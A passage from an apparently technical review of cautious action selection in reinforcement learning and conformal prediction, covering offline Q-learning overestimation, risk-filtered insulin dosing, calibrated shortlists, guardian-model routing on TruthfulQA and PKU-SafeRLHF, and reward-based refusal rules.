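The coefficient can be misleading when the mean is close to zero or negative. A standard deviation of 0.04 and a mean of 0.10 give a coefficient of 0.40, so the agent excludes the action even though the networks differ by no more than in the first example. If the mean is negative, as it would be for an action that probably leads to a collision, the coefficient is also negative, so the action passes any positive limit. A designer could avoid both problems by limiting the standard deviation directly.

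### Why unseen actions look too good

An agent in a simulator can try an action and see what happens. Other agents have to learn from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, which contSain no outcome for an action that nobody took. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that standard methods can fail badly in this situation.

The problem lies in how these methods learn long-run values. In Q-learning, a network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

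$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The maximum covers every action in the next state, whether or not the data contain it.

Suppose ten actions in the next state are all worth 1.0, but the data contain only one of them. The network estimates that action's value correctly, and its estimates for the other nine are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of those nine estimates will average about 1.74, so training will overstate the value of the preceding action by about 0.7. This is selection error again, but here it can build up, because each inflated value becomes part of the target for the state before it.

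An agent that can act in its environment can correct an overestimated action value by trying the action, receiving less reward than predicted and lowering the estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't test the action, so the error remains.

One experiment used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Two agents learned with the same algorithm from the same million steps of data, but only one had chosen the actions in those data. The other performed much worse in every trial. In another test, an agent learned from the recorded actions of a fully trained expert. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates became wildly unrealistic, and it failed to learn the task.

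Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the agent to actions that resemble those in the data. They prove that if outcomes are not random and each recorded episode continues to its end, an agent limited to recorded actions will do at least as well as the policy that produced the data, from any recorded state. The guarantee doesn't cover problems with random outcomes, where a single recorded result may have been lucky.

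### Keeping the actions that the data support

The restriction takes a simple form when the agent chooses from a list of separate actions. In the version of Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, one network learns to imitate the recorded behaviour and another estimates values. If $G(a \mid s)$ is the imitation network's probability for action $a$, the agent keeps the actions for which

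$$\frac{G(a \mid s)}{\max_b G(b \mid s)} > \tau,$$

and takes the one with the highest value. This method is called discrete batch-constrained Q-learning.

The same restriction applies to the maximum in the training formula, so the inflated value of an unsupported action can't raise the value estimates for earlier states. Adding a shortlist only when the agent acts doesn't give this protection, because a second model that estimates long-run risk or value may already have learned the errors during training.

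In the five-action example, the relative probabilities are 1, 0.63, 0.38, 0.30 and 0.20. With $\tau$ = 0.3, the agent keeps a, b and c, while d falls just below the threshold. This rule has an advantage over the top-3 rule when one action has a probability of 0.97, because the agent keeps only that action and can't reject it for one with a very low probability.

The filter has a corresponding weakness when the imitation network has no clear preference. If 100 actions are equally likely, all of them pass. The network may produce this output when it has no relevant data, in which case the filter removes the fewest actions where the value estimates are least reliable. The top-K rule would still keep only K actions, but its choice of which K would be close to arbitrary.

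Like K, the fraction $\tau$ moves the method between Q-learning and imitation. At $\tau$ = 0, practically every action passes and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, including its overestimation. As $\tau$ approaches 1, only the most likely action remains and the agent just imitates. The 2018 version covers a similar range by varying how many candidates it samples and how far it may adjust them.

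Fujimoto and colleagues tested batch-constrained Q-learning with $\tau$ = 0.3 on nine Atari games. For each game, a partly trained agent produced 10 million steps of data, with some random actions mixed in. In all nine games, batch-constrained Q-learning did better than every other method that learned from the same data. On most of them, however, it only matched the recorded agent with its random actions removed. They describe the result as closer to robust imitation than to true learning from a fixed data set.

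The setting of $\tau$ probably explains much of this. The recorded agent acted at random about 16% of the time, so in a game with six actions it would take its preferred action about 87% of the time and each of the others about 2.7% of the time. This gives each of the others a relative probability of about 0.03, far below 0.3. Wherever the imitation network is accurate, the shortlist therefore contains only one action, and the value estimates don't affect the choice. The experiment is good evidence that near-imitation is safer than unrestricted Q-learning, but it provides little evidence about shortlists of intermediate length.

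Comparing several values of $\tau$ would need more than one data set per game. *BAIL* (2019), which compares five methods on 62 data sets from simulated robots, reports that changing only the random seed used to produce the data can give drastically different results. With a single data set, one could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of $\tau$.

### Learning which action is cautious

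Hoel and colleagues decided in advance that giving way was the cautious action. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent can learn for itself which actions are cautious. In their simplest task, the agent sees an image of a handwritten digit and chooses one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions each name a digit, earning a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which the researchers call asking for help, always earns 0.25, but no help arrives and nothing marks the action as special. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing or letters, for which no digit is correct.

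The method prepares the agent for unfavourable possibilities. It has two settings, $k$ and $N$, and $k$ is unrelated to shortlist length.

1. Train many networks to predict the reward for each action, each from a different random start.
2. Draw $N$ of these networks at random and find the $k$ under which the current policy earns least.
3. Adjust the policy to do better on the average of those $k$, and repeat from step 2 with a new draw.

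The 1-of-20 agent prepares for the worst of 20 networks and is the most cautious agent tested. A 10-of-10 agent uses the average of 10 networks, so it is not cautious.

Suppose some networks assign probability 1 to a shoe being a 5, and the rest assign probability 1 to it being an 8. If the agent picks one of the two digits at random, its expected reward is at least 0.5 whichever networks are right, which is better than the 0.25 for asking for help. If the networks are split among five digits, no mixture of guesses can guarantee an expected reward above 0.2, so asking for help is better.

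The 1-of-20 agent asked for help with less than 2% of familiar digits, and even the most cautious agents identified about 97% of digits correctly. The agent asked for help with 29% of unfamiliar clothing images when it had to find one policy for the whole set, and with 89% when it worked out a policy for each image separately. For letters, which were also unfamiliar, the figures were at most 6% and 68%. Ordinary agents that each relied on a single network asked for help, on average, with about 2% of the clothing images and 1% of the letters.

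The difference arises because a network that is pessimistic about clothing images on average may be optimistic about one particular shoe. Optimising for each image separately finds the networks most pessimistic about that image. This is closer to what an agent faces when it has to act in one unfamiliar state, but it requires a new optimisation every time. Even with this method, the agent named a digit for about one clothing image in nine.

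Many of the letters for which the agent didn't ask for help look like digits, such as o, s and z. The networks presumably all classify an o as a 0, so there is no disagreement to serve as a warning. That is harmless in this task, but an agent could also fail to ask for help with a road hazard that resembles something familiar.

The agent also needs enough data to learn which action is safe. With noisy rewards and only 1% of the training images, making the method more pessimistic did not make the agent more cautious, because the networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action gives a small but steady reward. With 10% of the images, pessimism had an even stronger effect than with the full set. A preset fallback avoids this problem if the designer has chosen a suitable one.

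In a harder version, no action is safe in every case. Naming digit $a$ earns $a + 1$ if correct and loses $(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so naming 9 earns 10 or loses 1.22, while naming 0 earns 1 or loses 0.22. A random guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent names. When shown unfamiliar images, the more pessimistic agents chose lower digits. When the researchers added a help action in only some cases, those agents used it when it was available and otherwise chose low digits. A designer who preset a single fallback would have had to foresee both cases.

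The last task was driving on a small grid. In training, obstacles appeared only beside the road, but in the test they also appeared on it. The ordinary agents nearly always drove at full speed. The pessimistic ones drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. However, the current method works only in small environments and assumes that the agent is uncertain about rewards but knows how its actions change the state.

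The digits task also shows a problem with the top-K rule in unfamiliar states. People who can read digits rarely need help with them, so a policy that imitates them would give the help action almost no confidence. With K = 3, the shortlist for a picture of a shoe would contain three digits, and the agent would have to name one. If the help action were on every shortlist, the agent would choose it even for a clear 7, because it never fails and would have the lowest predicted risk. The help action therefore has to stay off the shortlist, and the agent needs a separate test for when to use it.

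### Filtering by risk first

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, reverse the two steps of the top-K rule. Predicted risk determines which actions survive, and estimated value decides between them. One of their tasks is to choose insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes. The controller sees recent glucose readings and doses but not, for example, what the patient has just eaten. Every three minutes, it goes through the following steps:

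1. It predicts the near-term risk of each dose, as a number from 0 to 1.
2. It keeps the doses with a risk of at most 0.25.
3. It gives each remaining dose a score based on the highest and lowest of five value estimates, $Q^+$ and $Q^-$:

$$\text{Score} = (1 - \text{Risk})\,Q^+ + \text{Risk}\,Q^-.$$

4. It takes the dose with the highest score. If no dose passed the filter, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

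This minimum-risk fallback is much more sensible than the one in the chess version of the threshold rule. If no action passed in the five-action example, this controller would take the safest action, e, instead of the riskiest, a.

The score is less cautious than it looks, because every dose that passes the filter has a predicted risk of 0.25 or less, so the highest estimate always gets at least three quarters of the weight. Suppose two doses both have a predicted risk of 0.2, and the estimates are all 7 for the first but range from 2 to 9 for the second. The first dose scores 7 and the second 7.6, so the controller chooses the dose whose value is more uncertain. Hoel and colleagues would treat that spread as a reason to exclude the action. In an unfamiliar state, this controller's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the risk predictor.

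The table shows average percentages of time for ten simulated adults over 14 days. The target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. PID is a classical feedback controller, and PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method without special safety measures.

| Controller | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk filter | 82.0 | 4.2 | 13.8 |
| PID | 80.4 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| PPO | 77.3 | 2.2 | 20.5 |
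| PPO with safety measures | 76.0 | 1.9 | 22.1 |

The risk filter kept patients' blood sugar in range the longest, but its lead over PID was small compared with the variation between patients (a standard deviation of at least 12 percentage points). Patients spent about 14 hours of the two weeks with low blood sugar under the filter, compared with about 7 hours under PPO. The filter struck a better balance between low and high blood sugar, but it did not minimise low blood sugar, which is more immediately dangerous. Adolescents spent 71.6% of the time in range under the filter, compared with 66.6% under PID, and had less low blood sugar than under PPO.

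These results don't isolate the effect of the filter, because the controller also has fixed rules that withhold insulin when glucose is clearly too low or falling, and a rule-based teacher guided it early in training. The tests used the same simulated patients as the training, so they provide little evidence about how the controller would perform on unfamiliar ones.

Liu and colleagues also varied the risk limit, using three random seeds for each setting. Raising the limit could substantially increase the time below 70 mg/dL. Each extra action that the filter lets through is riskier than those already admitted, and the agent will take it if its predicted reward is high enough, because the last step maximises value. Under the top-K rule, the last step minimises predicted risk, so a larger K makes the agent safer if the risk model is accurate.

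The controller may have used its fallback often. In an analysis of its predictions, the risk was above 0.25 at 47.6% of the steps. If these were the risks of the doses actually given, no dose had passed the filter at those steps and the controller was minimising predicted risk over all doses, as the top-K rule does when K covers every action.

Liu and colleagues recalculated the risks afterwards using the controller's own risk formula, with the actual next glucose response in place of the predicted one. The predicted and recalculated risks fell on the same side of the limit 98% of the time. This comparison tests the short-term glucose forecast but, as they acknowledge, not whether the formula measures clinical danger correctly.

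The controller also had to steer a simulated robot around hazards. On one task, it reduced the average safety cost from 110 under PPO to 37, while the reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. On another, the safety cost fell from 278 to 106 and the reward from 25.2 to 10.9. Some methods were safer but earned almost no reward, including one with a safety cost of 5.7 and a reward of −0.7 on the first task.

### A switch at 98% confidence

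Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, use the example of an agent crossing a bridge to ask how sure an agent should be before it gives up a safe action for a more efficient one. Sprinting carries a penalty of 1 and crawling a penalty of 20. Reaching the other side earns a reward of 100, while falling carries a penalty of 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, but sprinting ends in a fall unless conditions are benign.

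Let $\alpha$ be the agent's probability that conditions are benign. Sprinting then has an expected value of

$$-1 + 100\alpha - 1000(1-\alpha) = 1100\alpha - 1001,$$

and crawling is worth 80. The two are equal at $\alpha$ = 1081/1100, or about 0.983, so the agent should crawl until it is about 98% sure. If it starts from even odds and each favourable observation is twice as likely in benign conditions, it needs six of them before it sprints.

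Ganguly and Křetínský's method adds caution by evaluating each action under the worst probabilities within a certain distance of the agent's current model. The distance shrinks as the agent becomes more certain. In this example, the added caution lowers the values of sprinting and crawling by the same amount, so the switch stays at 98.3%. Ganguly and Křetínský point out that the rewards alone determine this threshold. An agent that maximised expected value would switch at the same point. The figures are also calculations, not results from an agent that learned the task.

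Oddly, the method penalises crawling, which is a good fallback because it succeeds whatever the conditions are. At even odds, crawling's cautious value is −682, although its real value is 80. A penalty based on disagreement between the two possible models would apply only to sprinting, because both models give crawling a value of 80 but they give sprinting 99 and −1,001. The switch would then move to about 99.8%, and the agent would need nine favourable observations instead of six.

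The sharp switch also makes the agent sensitive to overconfidence. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to benign conditions when the true probability is 0.90, it will sprint, with an expected value of −11 instead of 80.

### What the designs can show about ambiguity

A state may be ambiguous because it offers several good actions or because the models lack the data to judge it. The table shows how each design should respond in each case, based on how the design works. The experiments test only some of these responses.

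| Design | Several good actions, plenty of data | Too little relevant data |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on disagreement | Takes the one with the highest mean value | Usually takes the fallback action |
| Relative probability | Keeps the common ones and takes the one with the highest value | May keep one action or nearly all of them |
| Learned caution | Takes one with a high predicted reward | Prefers an action with a dependable reward |
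| Risk filter | Takes the highest-scoring one within the limit | Depends on the risk predictor's guess |
| Belief-dependent caution | Takes the one with the highest cautious value | Is cautious between known possibilities, but can't represent an unknown one |

The digits experiments test only uncertainty caused by missing data, because every familiar image has exactly one correct answer. The intersection experiment also includes uncertainty that more data would not remove. A quarter of the other vehicles stop at the intersection and the rest drive on, and the car can't know in advance which will stop.

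Disagreement between networks doesn't measure this second kind of uncertainty. Suppose an action succeeds 75% of the time and causes a collision 25% of the time. Ignoring the deductions for jerky driving, its average value is 0.5. With enough data, all ten networks will estimate about 0.5, so the coefficient will be close to zero and the action will easily pass the limit despite its high risk of collision. A designer therefore needs both a risk model and a measure of disagreement, since neither can replace the other.

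None of these experiments directly tests the claim that the top-K rule is more robust in ambiguous states. The driving and digits results suggest that, when data are missing, an agent benefits more from being able to reject all the ordinary actions than from any particular shortlist length.

### When a fallback is better than the least bad action

A fallback action is better than the safest shortlisted action if its expected harm is lower, including any harm from not continuing the task. This is difficult to judge because the shortlisted action's predicted risk is likely to be too low, especially in an unfamiliar state.

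Smith and Winkler's adjustment can change which action an agent should choose. Suppose the safest shortlisted action has a predicted risk of 0.05, comparable actions have an average risk of 0.30, and the fallback has a known risk of 0.10. In a familiar state, the prediction might be given a weight of 0.9, which makes the adjusted risk 0.075, so the shortlisted action is better. In an unfamiliar state, with a weight of 0.2, the adjusted risk is 0.25, so the fallback is better. An agent that compared the unadjusted risks would choose the shortlisted action in both states.

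The fallback must also be safe in the states where the agent will use it. Giving way works before the car enters the intersection, but stopping halfway across could cause a collision. Withholding insulin protects a patient whose glucose is falling but harms one whose glucose is already too high. In chess, every fallback is a move that may be a blunder, so the least bad shortlisted move is a reasonable choice.

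Taking the action with the lowest predicted risk, as Liu and colleagues do, adapts the choice to the state, unlike a preset fallback. But it needs the risk model to compare all the actions, including those whose risk it predicts least reliably. A preset fallback only needs the models to detect that something is wrong. The minimum-risk choice therefore suits familiar dangers, where every option is risky but the model can still rank them, while a preset fallback suits unfamiliar states if the designer has good reason to think it will be safe there.

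For a top-K agent, this suggests first checking whether several independently trained risk models agree about the shortlisted actions. If they agree and at least one action is within the absolute limit, the agent can apply the rule as usual. If they agree that every shortlisted action is too risky, it can extend the shortlist to look for a safer one. If they disagree widely about every shortlisted action, the agent should use the fallback, because a larger K will mostly add actions whose risk the models predict even less reliably.

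## Calibration studies: sets whose size is fixed by data

The cut-offs described so far came mostly from the designers' judgement. Hoel and colleagues chose their limit on disagreement after looking at the test episodes, and Rajendran and colleagues tried shortlists of three and five moves. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that computes the cut-off from recorded cases, so that the shortlist leaves out the right action at no more than a stated rate.

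### A cut-off from held-out cases

Suppose a designer holds back 19 states from training, each with a record of the action an expert took. For each state, the designer subtracts the policy's confidence in the expert's action from its confidence in its highest-confidence action. This gap is 0 in the eleven states where the expert took the highest-confidence action. In the other eight it is 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.14, 0.19, 0.26 and 0.41.

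The designer wants the shortlist to contain the expert's action at least 90% of the time. The 18th smallest of the 19 gaps is 0.26, so in each new state the agent keeps every action whose confidence is within 0.26 of the highest.

This works because a new state is a 20th case of the same kind. Its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, and it can exceed 0.26 only by being one of the two largest, which has a probability of 2/20. The confidences don't have to be accurate, because poor ones produce large gaps and therefore a large cut-off. With $n$ held-out cases and an error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the gap in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With fewer than nine cases and an error rate of 10%, that position is beyond the end of the list, so the agent has to keep every action.

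In the five-action example, the gaps are 0, 0.15, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32, so the agent keeps a, b and c. If one action has a confidence of 0.97, the agent keeps only that one, and if four actions have 0.25 each, it keeps all four. The top-3 rule would keep three actions in each of these states, which is two too many when one action is clearly favoured and one too few when four are tied.

In an unfamiliar state, this set, like the one produced by the relative-probability filter, may consist of a single wrong action or include nearly every action, because its size depends only on the policy's confidence.

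The same calculation can also set a fixed K if it uses the rank of the expert's action instead of the gap. Suppose the expert's action ranked first in eleven of the held-out states, second in four, third in two, fourth in one and seventh in one. The 18th smallest rank is 4, so a shortlist of four would miss the expert's action at most 10% of the time. This is a better basis for choosing K = 4 than guessing, but the agent still keeps four actions when only one is plausible.

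In both versions, the guarantee covers only the shortlist. The risk model may choose an action other than the expert's, and the 10% error rate does not measure how harmful that action is.

### Limiting the average loss

Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no error to any bounded loss, such as the severity of a safety violation. Let $\lambda$ be the setting that controls the size of the set, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on held-out case $i$, which lies between 0 and $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ grows. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, use, the designer takes the smallest $\lambda$ for which

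$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ held-out cases. The expected loss on a new case is then at most $\alpha$.

If the designer knew the new case's loss, they could keep the average loss over all $n+1$ cases at or below $\alpha$. The new case's expected loss would then also be at most $\alpha$, because each of these cases is equally likely to be the new one. The designer doesn't know that loss, so the formula uses its largest possible value, $B$. This can only make the set larger, and a larger set can't raise the loss.

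The allowance for the unknown case matters most when data are scarce. With $B$ = 1 and a budget of $\alpha$ = 0.10, the average held-out loss can be as high as 0.098 with 400 cases, but only 0.053 with 19.

The top-K rule can violate the condition that the loss never rises, because with an imperfect risk model a longer shortlist can lead the agent to a more harmful action. The method therefore can't use the true harm of the chosen action to set K. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) drops this condition. Its procedure starts from the setting believed to be safest, moves towards more aggressive ones and stops before the first that exceeds the budget. The guarantee is slightly weaker, because the expected loss may exceed $\alpha$ by an amount that depends on how far the setting moves when one held-out case is replaced by another.

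They tested this on answers to medical questions, using a filter that removes low-confidence claims. The loss is the share of the remaining claims that are false, and a stricter filter can raise it. Suppose an answer contains one false claim with a confidence of 0.9 and two true claims with confidences of 0.7 and 0.5. A third of the claims are false. Removing the least confident claim raises the false share to a half, and removing the next raises it to 100%. In the tests, the procedure kept the false share within every budget and retained at least as many true claims as the older methods.

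Such a search would find the longest top-K shortlist within the budget, not the safest one. In the earlier invented model, risk is lowest at K = 2, but a budget of 0.25 allows every K up to 6. The theorem also requires one setting that is safe in every case, which the top-K rule lacks unless the designer adds a safe fallback action.

### From asking a person to asking a second model

In 2023, Ren and colleagues used conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask for help. In their framework, KnowNo, a language model proposes next actions and a calibrated cut-off removes the implausible ones. The robot acts if only one action remains and asks a person if there are more. A robot told to fetch the cup from a table with two cups would ask which one. The size of the set is a crude trigger, however, because the remaining actions may be equally harmless, and then asking wastes the person's time.

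Overman and Bayati's Conformal Arbitrage keeps this structure but lets a guardian, which can be a more careful model or a person, give the answer. The primary model either scores actions for usefulness or is just cheap to run, while the guardian scores them for safety or accuracy.

1. Keep every action whose primary score $p$ is within $\lambda$ of the highest:

$$C_\lambda(x) = \left\{a : p(x,a) \ge \max_{a'} p(x,a') - \lambda\right\}.$$

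2. If only one action remains, take it without consulting the guardian.
3. Otherwise, take the remaining action with the highest guardian score $g$.

This is the top-K rule with a score gap in place of K. The loss is what the guardian gives up by choosing from the shortlist instead of from all actions:

$$L(\lambda) = \max_{a} g(x,a) - \max_{a \in C_\lambda(x)} g(x,a).$$

Suppose the guardian in the five-action example scores each action as one minus its predicted risk. With $\lambda$ = 0.26, the shortlist is a, b and c, and the guardian takes b, which scores 0.88. It would have taken e, which scores 0.98, if it could choose from all five, so the loss is 0.10. With $\lambda$ = 0.30, d joins the shortlist and the loss falls to 0.03.

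A larger set never raises this loss, so ordinary conformal risk control applies, and the expected loss on a new case is at most the budget $\alpha$. A stricter budget leads to a longer shortlist. The guarantee is relative to the guardian's best choice, so the loss is zero whenever that choice is on the shortlist, even if every action is terrible.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, given enough data, no other gap cut-off within the budget makes noticeably better use of the primary model. The result covers only gap cut-offs, so it doesn't show that a gap is the best basis for a shortlist.

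### What the language-model tests found

TruthfulQA is a set of 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, each with four options. Overman and Bayati used GPT-4.1-nano as the primary model and the much more expensive GPT-4.1 as the guardian. They set the guardian's score to 1 for its top answer if that answer was correct and to 0 otherwise, so a budget of 0.10 allows accuracy to fall at most ten percentage points below the guardian's. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and averaged the results over 30 random splits.

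| Policy | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Average options kept | Share sent to the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.559 | $0.03 | – | 0% |
| Budget 0.25 | 0.621 | $0.19 | 1.5 | 28% |
| Budget 0.20 | 0.672 | $0.23 | 1.8 | 34% |
| Budget 0.15 | 0.714 | $0.30 | 2.1 | 45% |
| Budget 0.10 | 0.766 | $0.41 | 2.6 | 62% |
| Budget 0.05 | 0.806 | $0.52 | 3.3 | 79% |
| Guardian alone | 0.833 | $0.62 | – | 100% |

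Tightening the budget from 0.25 to 0.05 raises accuracy from 0.62 to 0.81. Cost rises by a factor of 2.6 according to the paper's text, but by about 2.8 when calculated from its table. Accuracy stays within the budget at every level.

Much of the gain comes from using the better model more often. A router that sends questions to the guardian at random, at the same average cost, scores only 1.6 to 3.1 points lower at four of the budgets and slightly higher at the loosest one. On MMLU, a broader set of exam questions, the method's lead over the random router is at most 1.8 points. The gap in the primary model's scores therefore indicates which questions need the guardian, but not very reliably.

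The set sizes also show that the method works more like a switch between two models than like a shortlist. With a budget of 0.10, it kept a single option for 38% of the questions, so it must have kept about 3.6 of the four on average for the rest. This is probably because the primary model often gives similar scores to its lower-ranked options. If the scores are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, a cut-off below 0.60 keeps one option, and any larger cut-off keeps all four.

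In one variation, the guardian could choose from all four options for each question it received. Overman and Bayati report a gain of roughly 3 to 6 points, but their tables show a wider range, from 0.6 points at the tightest budget to 6.6 at the loosest. The extra cost was at most about 10%. The guardian received the same questions in both versions, so the gain comes entirely from options that the shortlist had removed. The 6.6-point gain corresponds to nearly a quarter of the questions that the guardian received at the loosest budget.

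Shortlisting therefore has a real drawback when the second model is better than the first at the same job. GPT-4.1 makes relatively few mistakes on these questions, so hiding options from it mostly hides right answers. The case for a shortlist is stronger when the second model measures only part of what matters, as with the chess blunder model.

The second main test used such a guardian, which chose only by harmlessness. The data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, where each prompt has two replies that people have rated for helpfulness and for the severity of any safety violation. Overman and Bayati kept 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful reply was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the primary model and scored helpfulness, while the guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity rating.

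| Policy | Matches the more helpful reply | Excess severity |
|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.519 | 0.676 |
| Budget 0.60 | 0.475 | 0.571 |
| Budget 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.245 |
| Budget 0.10 | 0.214 | 0.080 |
| Guardian alone | 0.156 | 0.000 |

The excess severity stayed within every budget, and at each one the method chose the more helpful reply 1 to 4 points more often than random switching would. The paper claims that the strictest budget more than doubles the guardian's helpfulness, but the increase from 0.156 to 0.214 is only about 37%.

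This test is weaker evidence than it looks. The primary model picked the more helpful reply 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The guardian used the human severity ratings directly, so it could not make the mistakes that a real safety model would. With only two replies to choose from, the shortlist contains one or both, so the experiment can't show how the method would behave with a long list of actions.

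### Sets of outcomes instead of actions

A conformal set can also contain possible outcomes. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider an agent that doesn't know the true state of affairs, such as a patient's diagnosis, but knows how good each action would be under each possibility. The set contains the true possibility with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The agent then takes the action with the best worst case within the set:

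$$a(x) = \arg\max_a \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y),$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the utility of action $a$ if $y$ is true. Suppose a doctor has three options with these invented utilities:

| Action | Harmless | Infection | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Full investigation | 5 | 6 | 8 |

If the set contains only "harmless", the rule sends the patient home. If it also contains "infection", the worst cases are 4, 7 and 5, so the rule chooses antibiotics. If all three are plausible, the worst cases are 0, 1 and 5, so it chooses the investigation. The agent becomes more cautious as the situation gets more ambiguous, without anyone labelling actions as cautious in advance. Every action remains available, whereas a top-K shortlist based on what doctors usually do might exclude the investigation.

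The worst-case utility of the chosen action also serves as a certificate. If the set contains "harmless" and "infection", the utility will be at least 7 unless the true diagnosis lies outside the set, which happens in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases overall. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is the best way to act on a set when the agent knows only how often such sets contain the truth. They also prove that an agent that wants the highest average certificate can achieve it with well-designed sets. In their tests on medical diagnosis and recommendation, the method gave higher utility than earlier conformal methods at the same level of safety.

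The drawback is that the rule ignores possibilities outside the set. Suppose the probabilities are 0.70 for harmless, 0.29 for infection and 0.01 for a tumour, and that missing a tumour has a utility of −1,000. An agent that maximises expected utility would choose the investigation, because its expected utility is 5.3 and those of the other two actions are negative. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the set can leave out the tumour, and the rule still chooses antibiotics. Designing sets to maximise the certificate can make the problem worse, since leaving out a disastrous possibility raises the certificate more than leaving out an equally unlikely but mild one. The method therefore suits frequent moderate harms better than rare disasters, unless $\alpha$ is very small.

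*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a guarantee on the overall miss rate may not protect the patients who receive a particular recommendation. Suppose a system recommends surgery for 5% of patients, and those recommendations miss their certificate 60% of the time while all others miss theirs 2% of the time. The overall rate is 4.9%, which is within a limit of 5%.

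Their version requires the certificate to hold with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for each action separately, among the cases where the agent takes that action. This is harder to achieve than separate guarantees for, say, men and women, because changing a set can change the recommended action and so move a patient from one group to another.

Zhu and colleagues prove that sets with this property give a policy that meets the stronger guarantee, but the policy may be more cautious than necessary. For example, a specialised treatment may be best for a few easy cases and bad elsewhere. An unrestricted policy could use it only in the easy cases, but the set-based policy may fall back to a safe default even in those cases because of uncertainty about nearby ones. In experiments on two real data sets, their method brought the error rates for individual actions closer to the target.

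Separate guarantees for each action also need more data. Basic conformal prediction at $\alpha$ = 0.05 needs at least 19 held-out cases, and it would take about 380 cases to get 19 of an action that the agent takes 5% of the time.

### How far a new policy may depart from a safe one

The main method of Prinster and colleagues applies calibration to whole policies. A designer has a safe policy $\pi_0$, with recorded outcomes, and a new policy $\pi_t$ that promises better results but has never run. The method mixes them by capping each action's probability:

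$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\left(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a \mid x)\right).$$

Suppose the safe policy has the probabilities from the five-action example, which fall from 0.40 for a to 0.08 for e, and the new policy gives the same actions, in order, probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. With $\beta$ = 1, the smaller of each pair is 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.08. Dividing by their sum gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. The agent takes e 20% of the time, compared with 8% under the safe policy and 60% under the new one. With $\beta$ = 3, it takes e 37.5% of the time. The agent follows the safe policy when $\beta$ is very small and the new policy when $\beta$ is very large.

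The method estimates a mixture's risk before running it by reweighting the recorded outcomes. With $\beta$ = 1, a harm that followed action e counts 2.5 times, because the mixture takes e 2.5 times as often as the safe policy did, and a harm that followed action a counts one eighth as much. The method then raises $\beta$ in steps until the reweighted risk, including an allowance for the unknown next case, exceeds the budget, and keeps the last value that stayed within it.

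Simply picking the boldest policy with an acceptable estimate would invite selection error. Prinster and colleagues instead calibrate the search itself. They prove that the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha,\, B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the relative change in $\beta$ when one recorded case is replaced. With $\alpha$ = 0.10, $B$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.02, the bound is 0.118. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

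Like a quantilizer, this policy caps how much more likely an action can be than under the safe policy, but the cap depends on recorded outcomes. It also limits harms that nobody recorded. In the example with $\beta$ = 1, no action is more than 2.5 times as likely as under the safe policy, so the expected unrecorded harm in that state is at most 2.5 times the safe policy's, by the same reasoning as for the probability-floor bound.

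The policy also explores in the learning sense, because it samples its actions. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a simulated problem modelled on protein design, where many sequences are infeasible. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With a budget above 0.6, the search found slightly better sequences than it did without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, on choosing training data, the policy stayed within a budget of 0.2, and the resulting predictions were sometimes better than the uncapped policy's.

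These results suggest that limited exploration can be more productive than unlimited exploration. They are less informative about dangerous settings, because a bad action here only wasted a trial. A budget that allows failure more than 60% of the time would be unacceptable for a robot or a drug dose.

### Language-model agents that can refuse

An agent that can refuse to act needs a rule for when to do so. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, tests whether language models find the right rule when the prompt states the rewards. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 8 and refusing earns 0, answering with confidence $c$ has an expected value of

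$$c - 8(1-c) = 9c - 8,$$

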